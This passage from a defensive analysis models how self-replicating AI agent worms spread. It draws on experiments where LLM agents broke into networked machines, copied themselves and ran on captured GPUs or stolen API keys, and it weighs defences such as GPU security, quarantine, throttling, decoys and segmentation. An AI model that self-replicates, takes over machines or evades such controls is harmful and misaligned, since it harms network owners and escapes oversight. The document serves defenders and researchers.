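| 10 | 144 | 20 | 5.2 | 25 |
| 20 | 207 | 20 | 8.3 | 28 |
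| 45 | 274 | 20 | 11.7 | 32 |

Growth is steady during the first round, because each attempt targets a host that hasn't been tried before, and slows once most of the remaining hosts are hard to compromise. Every remaining host would eventually be compromised, even though the curve could easily look like a plateau at 22 hosts after five rounds.

*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when language models worked through sets of coding, mathematics and reasoning problems. Trying each unsolved problem in turn gave steady progress in the first round and diminishing returns afterward. Staying with each problem until it was solved did much worse, because a few very hard problems used up the budget. On a set of school mathematics problems, a small Llama model solved 81% in one round, but only 34% when it stayed with each problem and made the same total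 number of attempts.

How slowly the curve flattens depends on how many targets have a success probability near zero. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that the share of problems unsolved after *k* tries falls as a power of *k* only if the distribution of success probabilities follows a power law near zero. For the small Llama model on Python problems, Meir and colleagues estimated the exponent at 0.34. With that exponent, halving the number of unsolved problems takes nearly eight times as many tries per problem.

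### The slowing in the Toronto-led runs

Guan and colleagues think the worm slowed because most of the remaining machines were hard to take over, and their counts of attempts and successes on each machine support this. The table groups the machines by success rate, where success means gaining administrator control.

| Machines | Attempts | Successes | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 easiest | 310 | 210 | 1.5 |
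| 11 in the middle | 376 | 108 | 3.5 |
| 6 hardest | 310 | 19 | 16 |

As a rough test, we can assume that every machine in a group has the group's average success rate and that the worm tries the remaining machines in turn, spacing its 66 attempts per run evenly over the week. The success rate per attempt would then fall from 44% in the first round to 33% in the second and 24% in the third. Allowing for the 12% of controlled machines on which no copy started, this model gives about 17 copies after five days and 21 after seven. The real runs reached 16 or 17 after about five days and averaged 20.4 at the end.

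The final total was bound to be close, because the success rates come from the same runs. The timing is a fairer test, but it checks only one point on the curve. The assumption that attempts are evenly spread is also doubtful, because each run began with a single copy.

Other causes could produce a similar curve. Attempts on hard machines may take longer. Failed attacks sometimes left a service unresponsive, which would make the next attempt harder. The worm compromised one machine that required a password from elsewhere in the network in 11 of 38 attempts. That could reflect a steady 29% chance per attempt, or almost no chance before the worm had the password and a good chance afterward.

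A log of each attempt's target, start time, end time and result would distinguish these explanations. If unequal difficulty caused the slowing, the number of attempts per day should hold steady while the share that succeed falls, and the success rate on each machine should stay the same all week. If attempts per day fell, that would point to slower attempts or a shortage of inference. If the success rate on particular machines rose suddenly after the worm found a password, that would show their difficulty wasn't fixed.

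The runs ended before the worm reached a true ceiling. According to the published counts, it broke into every machine in at least one of the 15 runs, so none was beyond its ability. It succeeded in about one of every 50 attempts on each of the two hardest machines. At that rate, it would have an even chance of breaking into a given one of them after about 35 attempts, or roughly ten weeks at the pace of the experiment.

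### How far cheaper inference raises the cost ceiling

For a worm that depends on captured accelerators, a hard machine is not worth infecting if the infection uses more inference than the machine will supply, on average, before someone cleans it. An average host in the Toronto-led illustration adds 0.52 slots, so it supplies about 175 slot-hours if it stays infected for 14 days.

An attempt in those runs used at most about 25 slot-hours, so a worm gains at least as much compute from a machine as it uses to compromise it if that takes no more than about seven attempts. The 27 easiest of the 33 machines meet this condition. If inference took a tenth as much compute, the limit would rise to about 70 attempts, and the other six would meet it too. This assumes that hard machines are as likely as easy ones to have a usable GPU. A worm with spare slots might also attack machines that would return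 less compute than it used on them.

On a larger network, the gain depends on how many machines have a success probability near zero. If the exponent of 0.34 applied to break-ins, ten times as many attempts on each machine would cut the number of uninfected machines by slightly more than half. The exponent comes from a small model solving Python problems and may be quite wrong for hacking, but the calculation illustrates how a large gain in efficiency could extend reach only modestly.

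Cheaper inference can also make longer attempts affordable. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on two simulated, undefended networks by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Against some targets, a better model helps more than extra tokens. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the harder network, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

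If a machine has no usable flaw, *p*_j is exactly zero and repeated attempts don't help. A thousand attempts cost a thousand times as much as one, and all of them fail.

### Final size when people clean hosts

Removal can end an outbreak while vulnerable hosts remain. In the SIR model, let *z* be the share of susceptible hosts that the worm infects before it dies out. Each infected host makes *R* successful attacks on average, spread evenly over infected, cleaned and susceptible hosts alike. A given host therefore receives *Rz* of them on average over the whole outbreak, and the chance that it receives none is e^(−*Rz*). Hosts that receive none are the share 1 − *z* that escapes, so

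*z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*).

One solution is always *z* = 0. *The effect of host population heterogeneity on epidemic outbreaks* (2023) shows that there is exactly one other solution when *R* is above 1, even in a more general model. This second solution is 31% for *R* = 1.2, 58% for *R* = 1.5, 80% for *R* = 2 and 94% for *R* = 3. The large outbreaks that Thompson and colleagues simulated with *R* = 2 ended at 70% to 86%, which is consistent with the 80% solution.

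Differences between hosts reduce the final size of an outbreak. *On the spread of epidemics in a closed heterogeneous population* (2008) finds that outbreaks are less severe when hosts vary more in susceptibility, and *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (2026) proves that, for a given average susceptibility, a uniform population has the largest outbreak. Suppose half of the hosts are immune and the other half are twice as susceptible as average. With *R* = 1.5, the outbreak starts as it would in a uniform population but infects 29% of all hosts rather than 58%.

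The equation doesn't apply to the Toronto-led runs, because nobody cleaned the machines during them. Without removal, *R* has no upper limit and *z* is 1, so the equation can't explain why those runs slowed.

It is also a poor fit for agents that skip infected machines. It predicts that many hosts will escape because attacks increasingly land on hosts that can no longer be infected. Agents that share a target list avoid most of these wasted attacks. If all targets were equally easy and *R* were 1.5, a worm of this kind would keep growing until it had nearly run out of targets, well past 58% of them.

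The spread would stop sooner if some machines were harder to infect than others, because the easier ones would tend to be infected first. *R* is proportional to the success probability, so a worm that starts with *R* = 1.5 begins to shrink once the average success probability on the remaining machines has fallen by a third. In the rough model of the Toronto-led network, this happens after about 20 infections.

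For the spread to stop, cleaned hosts must also stay immune. An agent may get back in through a different flaw, and infection then persists at some level, as in the text-worm model. The worm must also have no outside supply of inference, because such a supply could sustain its spread even with *R* below 1.

### From 33 vulnerable machines to real networks

On a real network, the Toronto-led worm's 62% could apply at most to reachable machines with a flaw the model can use, and only after a similar effort of about two attempts per machine.

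If a company had 10,000 reachable machines and 500 of them had usable flaws as difficult as those in the experiment, a similar effort would infect about 310 of the 500, or 3% of all the company's machines. How long this would take depends mainly on the other 9,500. In the next table, the worm has ten slots and makes 66 attempts a week, as in the Toronto-led runs.

| Effort spent on machines with no usable flaw | Equivalent full attempts | Time needed |
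|---|---|---|
| None, because the agent recognizes them at once | 1,000 | 15 weeks |
| One-twentieth of an attempt each time | 1,950 | 29 weeks |
| A full attempt each time | 20,000 | 6 years |

Captured accelerators would speed this up, but they might be scarce too. With GPUs on 1% of machines, the payback time in the earlier illustration was 88 days, and it would be about 170 days using the middle row of the table. Such a worm would probably be found, or its model superseded, long before its spread leveled off. The plateau on 33 machines is therefore weak evidence about the final size of an outbreak on a large, sparse network. It would be more useful to measure how quickly an agent can give up on a machine it can't break into, which neither experiment tested.

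There is also little evidence about how many GPU servers an agent could reach. Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-center GPUs shipped over four years, most of them with enough memory to run their worm's model. They divided Nvidia's data-center revenue by typical GPU prices, but the prices they cite give a range of 12 to 19 million.

In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year to find exposed servers running Ollama, a popular program that runs open-weight models and has no built-in login. They found 16,059 on February 13, 2026, up from 10,473 a year earlier. The 2026 count is about 0.1% of the number of GPUs shipped.

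The two numbers measure different things, and neither gives the accelerator share *g*. Many of the exposed servers may have no GPU, since the most common model on them, found on about 6,400 servers a day by January 2026, is only 271 megabytes and can run on an ordinary processor. But the scan covered only one program and could not detect GPU servers inside company networks, which a worm already inside might reach. The number of household devices that are reachable, vulnerable and able to run a model is unknown.

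The scan is more informative about how long weaknesses last. Xu and colleagues followed servers whose software predated the fixes for five known flaws. By the end of the study, at most 2.9% had upgraded at the same address, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. For each flaw, 882 to 1,796 new addresses appeared with software that was already out of date. Vulnerable servers therefore keep appearing, and a worm that had infected all the existing ones would soon find more.

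Turnover also removes infected hosts without anyone noticing the worm. About 6% of the exposed addresses disappeared each day, so the average stay was about 17 days. If a worm lost its accelerator hosts at that rate, *R* would be about 3 with the Toronto-led payback time of 140 hours. With GPUs on only 1% of machines, *R* would be 0.2, and the worm would die out even if nobody tried to stop it. The real loss rate may be lower, because a server can change its address and keep running, and the servers that stay online longest would give a worm the most inference.

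## Which parameters defenders can change

For a worm that runs on captured accelerators, the reproduction number *R* = *s*·*g*/(*W*·*γ*) is the average number of accelerator hosts that each captured one infects before someone removes the worm from it. Defenders can lower the accelerator share *g*, raise the amount of inference needed per infection *W*, or raise the removal rate *γ*. Halving *g*, doubling *W* or doubling *γ* would halve *R*. In the Toronto-led illustration, *R* is 2.4 if hosts stay infected for 14 days on average, and any one of these changes would lower it to 1.2.

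However, the changes don't slow the worm equally. Its growth rate is *s*·*g*/*W* − *γ*, which equals *γ*(*R* − 1). If two worms have the same *R* above 1, the one with the higher *γ* therefore grows faster. The changes also have different effects if the worm has slots outside the network. The last two columns of the table use the earlier example with ten outside slots and a mean cleaning time of 70 hours, where each change lowers *R* from 0.5 to 0.25.

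| Change | Doubling time, no outside slots | New infections a day, ten outside slots | Hosts infected at once, ten outside slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 days | 6.6 | 19 |
| Half the accelerator share *g* | 49 days | 4.4 | 13 |
| Twice the cost per infection *W* | 49 days | 2.2 | 6 |
| Twice the removal rate *γ* | 24 days | 4.4 | 6 |

Doubling *W* does best because it also makes the outside slots less productive.

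The effects multiply, so several small changes can together reduce *R* substantially. Dividing *g* by 1.34 and multiplying both *W* and *γ* by 1.34 would lower *R* from 2.4 to 1. Changes this small would do very little against a worm with the Palisade payback time of 2.3 hours, because its *R* would be about 146 if hosts stayed infected for 14 days.

### Protecting the accelerators

Defenders can lower *g* by reducing the number of GPU machines that agents compromise, or by making it harder to run a model on those machines.

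The first is a fairly small job. If a company has 10,000 machines and 1% of them have suitable GPUs, securing 50 of those 100 would roughly halve *g*. Finding all the machines with suitable GPUs is difficult, since they may include workstations and forgotten test servers as well as the main cluster.

Limits on who can start a model server are less reliable when they are set on the server itself, because an agent with administrator control can change them. Guan and colleagues' worm could edit its own code, so they decided that enforcement "must reside in a privilege domain the agent cannot reach" and put their controls in the software that ran the virtual machines and in the surrounding network. A company could do the equivalent for its GPU servers by using a job scheduler or network equipment that the servers' own administrator accounts can't alter.

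Network rules can also make a captured GPU less useful. If only approved machines can connect to a GPU server, most copies on other machines can't send it inference requests. The GPU could still serve copies running on the same server.

Keys to commercial model services need protection too, because a stolen key lets a worm run inference without a GPU of its own. Guan and colleagues deliberately kept their worm from using any keys or cloud accounts it found, but they warn that a future worm could use them. Spending caps and keys that expire quickly would limit how much it could use, and an account's owner can often set them up in a day.

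### Signs of an infection

Air and colleagues list four signs of a self-replicating agent: large file transfers, unusual GPU use, new model servers and network scanning. They caution that large transfers and model servers are routine wherever people work with AI models. Their agents also moved files and set up copies differently from run to run, so there was no fixed pattern to look for.

Guan and colleagues saw other signs of the worm, including unusual outgoing connections, new login keys, and the same passwords in use on many machines. They did not try to hide the worm but expect that a real attacker would, so these signs may be absent from an actual outbreak.

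GPU use is probably the most useful of these signs because the worm's growth depends on it. Each infection takes 73 slot-hours, or up to 15 hours on a fully used GPU with five slots. A captured GPU that supplied the compute for one infection a day would be busy about 60% of the time. A worm that used less GPU time to avoid attention would spread more slowly.

Administrators of a shared cluster can compare each GPU's load with the jobs people have scheduled. This is harder on a researcher's workstation, where jobs aren't scheduled. Watching only GPU machines also keeps false alarms manageable. If a system wrongly flags 1% of machines each day, monitoring 100 GPU machines produces one false alarm a day, while monitoring 10,000 machines of all kinds produces 100.

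Modern security software looks for suspicious behavior, such as one machine scanning many others, as well as known malicious code. Halstead and Righetti think detecting such behavior may limit even worms that use previously unknown flaws. Neither 2026 experiment tested this kind of detection against these agents.

### Removing infected machines faster

The average time a host stays infected, 1/*γ*, is the time people take to notice the infection plus the time they take to isolate the machine. Suppose noticing takes 14 days, about the median that Mandiant reports for intrusions, and isolation takes three. Automatic isolation within minutes would cut the total from 17 days to 14 and lower *R* by only 18%. To halve *R* without faster isolation, people would have to notice infections in five and a half days.

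Automatic isolation matters more once people know what to look for. If they then notice each new infection within a day but take three more days to isolate it, automating isolation would cut the total delay from four days to one. Security staff can set this up in advance, but they need to trust their alerts, because a false alarm could interrupt a GPU job that has been running for weeks.

Cleaning a machine does little good if surviving copies of the worm still have a password for it. If the worm quickly retook half of the GPU hosts each time defenders cleaned them, each host would be infected twice on average and supply inference for twice as long in total, which would cancel out a doubling of *γ*. Defenders therefore have to change stolen passwords and keys on every system that accepts them, which takes much longer than disconnecting one machine.

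Removing a text worm also means clearing its text from files and memory. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives an invented example in which isolating agents and preventing the text from persisting reduces the reproduction number of a mixed population from 1.092 to 0.381.

### How fast a quarantine has to be

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues asked how quickly an automatic system would have to react to contain a worm like Code Red. They simulated 360,000 vulnerable hosts and a worm that scanned 10 times a second from each infected host. They counted the worm as contained if, in 95% of outbreaks, it infected no more than 1% of the hosts within 24 hours.

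"Internet Quarantine" compared two methods of containing a worm. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from each machine known to be infected, so the system has to identify every infected machine separately. This method worked if the system reacted within 20 minutes of each infection. Content filtering blocks any traffic that contains the worm's code, so one detection protects everyone. This method worked if the system reacted within two hours of the start of the outbreak.

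The 20-minute limit follows from the classic model. With these numbers, *K* is about 3 per hour, so an infected host takes 20 minutes on average to infect another. Blocking the infected host sooner than that keeps *R* below 1.

This result also applies to a reasoning agent, with the payback time replacing the 20 minutes. Defenders would have about 140 hours to isolate each accelerator host in the Toronto-led illustration, which is long enough for people to do it if they noticed the infection promptly. They would have 2.3 hours in the Palisade case, so they would need to automate the isolation.

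Content filtering loses most of its advantage over blacklisting when an agent devises a new attack for each machine. Moore and colleagues note that if a worm's code differed on every host, each host would need its own filter, and filtering would work no better than blacklisting. Such an agent comes close to this case. The model's weights stay the same from copy to copy, but a filter that matched them would also block legitimate users downloading the same files.

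These reaction times assume that every network takes part. With content filtering and a two-hour reaction time, the worm infected more than a quarter of hosts when 75% of customer networks took part. It infected fewer than 5% when the 40 best-connected internet providers did the filtering instead, because most traffic between networks passes through them.

Filtering most routes did not contain faster worms. At 100 scans a second, the worm infected at least 18% of hosts even when the 100 best-connected providers filtered traffic on 99.7% of the paths between networks. Reacting within a second didn't help, because the worm spread over the remaining paths.

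Blocking half the paths halves *K* for a worm that scans at random, but it wouldn't slow a reasoning agent in the same way. An agent that is short of inference can use it on machines it can still reach, so it may not slow down until those run out. Filtering at internet providers would also miss an agent moving within one company's network.

### Limiting new connections

*Throttling Viruses* (Williamson, 2002) proposed limiting how fast a computer can connect to machines it hasn't contacted recently. Normal users make few such connections, while a scanning worm makes as many as it can.

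Twycross and Williamson (2003) built such a program, described in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*. It allows unlimited connections to the five machines contacted most recently. It queues requests to connect to any other machine and releases the requests for one machine each second. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the program blocks all new connections.

The throttle stopped the Nimda worm in a quarter of a second, after one connection had got through. A version for the type of traffic Slammer sends stopped Slammer in 0.02 seconds. The throttle took 5.4 seconds to stop a test worm that made 20 connections a second, and five connections got through in that time.

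The throttle limits attacks from the computer it runs on but doesn't protect that computer from infection. Without throttles, the Nimda worm infected all 16 machines on a network in just over 20 minutes. Installing throttles on a quarter or half of the machines made little difference. With throttles on three-quarters, Nimda infected about half the machines in the same time and hadn't reached all 16 after 70 minutes. It didn't spread when every machine had a throttle.

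Limiting how often a computer can contact new machines would hardly affect a reasoning agent. A limit of one new machine a second allows 86,400 a day, while the Toronto-led worm made about 66 attempts in a week. Even an agent that first checked every machine on a network of 10,000 would finish in less than three hours at that rate. To slow it, defenders would have to set the limit at a few new machines a day. That could work for a printer or a model server that always contacts the same few machines, but not for most people's laptops.

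A similar problem affects methods that look for failed connections. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Jung, Schechter and Berger, 2004) combines a limit on new connections with a count of how often a computer's first attempts to contact other machines fail. A worm that guesses addresses often fails to connect, but an agent working from a list of real machines usually connects and fails later, during the break-in.

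Those later failures could still reveal it, and the agents in the Toronto-led study failed often. A series of rejected logins and malformed requests from a colleague's computer is a good reason to raise an alarm, even if they arrive slowly.

### Making each infection cost more

Fixing the easiest weaknesses raises *W* because the worm then has to attack harder machines. In the Toronto-led runs, the worm needed about 3.0 attempts for each machine it took over. Fixing the 16 easiest machines would have left 17 targets, about half as many, and raised that figure to 5.4, assuming the worm did no better or worse on those 17. *W* would then have been about 1.8 times as high.

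Owners can fix many of these weaknesses immediately without a patch, by changing a default password or correcting a badly configured service, but they first have to know about them. Guan and colleagues suggest using the same kind of agent to find weaknesses before an attacker does, though people would still have to fix them. An attempt by their worm used at most about 25 slot-hours, or $8–17 on a rented A100 serving three requests at once. Testing 10,000 machines once would therefore cost at most about $170,000, and cheaper inference would lower both this cost and the attacker's.

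Decoys are machines that look real but that nobody has a reason to use. They existed in the era of Code Red, when a program called LaBrea answered scans of unused addresses and kept the worm's threads waiting. Moore and colleagues thought it unclear how well this would work even under ideal conditions. Decoys may be more useful against an agent that spends hours of inference on each target.

Decoys help more with detection than with raising an agent's costs. Suppose five of the 100 machines an agent can see are decoys, and it chooses targets at random. Wasting 5% of its attempts raises *W* by only about 5%, but the chance that it has attacked a decoy passes 50% after 14 attempts. At the pace of the Toronto-led experiment, that would take a day and a half, and the worm would have made about four copies by then. Any serious attempt to log in to a decoy is suspicious, so false alarms should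 be rare. These figures assume that the agent can't recognize a decoy, which neither 2026 experiment tested.

### Whether AI can make patching fast enough

Halstead and Righetti found little recent data on how quickly people install patches. Figures from 2008–14 suggest that half of users had installed a patch after around 100 days. For widely used software today, they think it plausible that 90% of installations happen within two weeks to three months. They cite faster patching in a 2021 emergency, when attackers were already exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail server. Owners had patched 80% of servers after 10 days and more than 92% after 23. They also cite a report that the median time to fix serious flaws found by hired testers fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 in 2025.

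Attackers can now move much faster than this. In a test that Halstead and Righetti describe, Claude Mythos wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recent flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of a patch becoming available.

AI can also write patches, but Halstead and Righetti expect it to have less effect on how quickly people install them. Suppose a vendor takes 10 days to write a patch and a typical user takes another 30 to install it. If AI reduced the writing time to one day, the user's machine would be vulnerable for 31 days instead of 40. A worm with a payback time of 140 hours could grow about 200-fold in 31 days.

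They therefore think that models better at finding and exploiting flaws would increase the risk from worms for the first two weeks to three months after release. Defenders might begin to benefit after 6 to 12 months, if people replace older software with versions that developers have checked with AI. But Xu and colleagues saw few upgrades among exposed Ollama servers, so patching may be slowest on some of the machines that could supply a worm with inference.

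### Reducing the number of reachable machines

Segmentation divides a network into parts and limits the connections between them. Guan and colleagues recommend it along with zero trust, which requires separate authorization for every access request, even one from a machine already inside the network. Their test network had neither, so the results don't show how much either would help.

The formula for *R* assumes plentiful targets and leaves out reachability, but a simple model shows how limiting reachability can still stop a worm. Suppose the worm eventually infects all *m* vulnerable machines in a segment, and each has a probability *h* of providing a route into a new segment, for example through a saved password. An infected segment then leads to an average of *m*·*h* others, and the worm dies out if this average is below 1. With 50 vulnerable machines per segment and an *h* of 4%, the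 average is 2. Reducing segments to 20 vulnerable machines would lower it to 0.8 if *h* stayed the same.

Neither *m* nor *h* depends on inference speed. Faster inference would let a worm spread through each segment sooner but wouldn't open a route to the next one. A more skilled model could increase both numbers, since more machines would be vulnerable to it and it would find more routes between segments.

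Segmentation also limits how many accelerators the worm can reach. With a *g* of 0.10, the worm infects about ten machines for every one that supplies inference. In a segment with five vulnerable machines, it would gain an average of 0.5 accelerator hosts. It would gain none if the GPU servers were in a separate segment that it couldn't reach.

With smaller segments, more of people's ordinary work crosses the boundaries, and each exception made for it adds a route an agent could use. Network staff have to find out which connections the business needs before they block the rest, so segmentation usually takes longer to put in place than the other measures.

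### Which changes are most practical

The times in this table are rough estimates for a large company.

| Parameter | Main measures | Who can act | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator share *g* | Secure GPU servers, restrict access to them, cap spending on model services | GPU and account administrators | Days to weeks | Doesn't affect slots outside the network |
| Removal rate *γ* | Watch GPU use, isolate machines automatically, change passwords | Security staff | Weeks to set up | Depends on noticing the infection |
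| Cost per infection *W* | Fix simple weaknesses | Owners of all machines, software vendors | Weeks to months | Better models and cheaper inference undo it |
| Reachable hosts | Segment the network, limit access between machines | Network administrators | Months | Saved passwords and exceptions open routes |

GPU servers are the best place to start defending against a worm that needs captured accelerators. Both *g* and *γ* depend on those machines, and there are far fewer of them than ordinary computers. A company that secured half of its GPU servers and removed infections from the others twice as fast would cut *R* to a quarter.

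This wouldn't be enough against an attacker with rented hardware or a pool of captured servers elsewhere. Fixing simple weaknesses and segmenting the network would still help, because they limit what the worm can infect regardless of where it runs inference. Decoys would also help, and they are quick to install.

### What network defenders cannot change

A company can't slow the improvement of AI chips or recall model weights that people have already downloaded. It has little influence over *s*, the number of inference slots each accelerator provides, which tends to rise as hardware and software improve. It also can't shut down slots on other people's networks.

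These limits mean that a reduction in *R* doesn't last. If defenders halve *R* and inference becomes 1.8 times more efficient each year, a worm recovers in about 14 months. With a sixfold gain each year, it recovers in less than five months. Defenders would have to keep making similar reductions, except where the worm can no longer reach a machine or exploit a flaw in it.

Weights that are already public also set a minimum for what attackers can do. The weights don't improve, but people can build better harnesses for them and give them information about new flaws. Safety training offers little protection here because attackers can remove it with further training, as Air and colleagues point out.

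### What developers and governments can do

Developers have more control over models they haven't released. Halstead and Righetti, of the research organization GovAI, surveyed cybersecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records between July 2025 and January 2026. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents. The survey asked them to assume that AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write extremely powerful exploits within three months. It then compared three ways of releasing such a model:

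- **Open release.** Anyone can download the weights, and the model doesn't refuse harmful requests.
- **Closed access with safeguards.** The weights stay private, and the model refuses to find flaws or write exploits.
- **A head start for defenders.** Four large software companies and three vetted groups of security testers get an unrestricted version for four months. The public has closed access with safeguards during that time, and then the developer releases the weights.

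If developers released such a model openly, the median expert gave a 41% chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026, about three and a half times the experts' estimate without it. The median forecaster gave 15%, about three times the forecasters' estimate without it. In each group, the median respondent thought either of the more cautious policies would reduce the risk, but individual estimates of the reduction varied widely.

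Respondents expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers, and many worried that capable groups would steal the weights. Several doubted that four months was enough to fix all the flaws defenders might find. Some thought releasing the weights afterward would cancel much of the benefit.

The survey concerned AI that helps people write a powerful exploit for a conventional worm, not agents that reason about each machine. The difference matters most for the head start. Four software companies can patch their own products, which would remove many of a conventional worm's targets, but they can't correct default passwords or badly configured servers on other organizations' networks. To help against a reasoning agent, early access would have to reach the organizations that run networks, or security companies working for them. Anthropic took a step in this direction in 2026 when it initially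 gave Claude Mythos to about 150 vetted organizations.

Many defenders may already have a head start of about this length, given Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. A company with access to the best closed models could use that time to search its own network for flaws, if the developer's safeguards allowed it. If the company fixed flaws at the 37-day median for serious ones, and fixed a constant share of the remaining flaws each day, it would fix about 90% of those it found at the start within four months.

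Governments can do some things that no single company can. Halstead and Righetti say that public policy may speed up patch installation more than AI does. Governments could also help internet providers agree in advance on how to block infected machines, since quarantine in the simulations required dozens of providers to act together.

An outbreak could also start in a research laboratory. Guan and colleagues recommend that independent reviewers check the containment of experiments like theirs, with minimum requirements for network isolation, monitoring and a way to shut the agents down.
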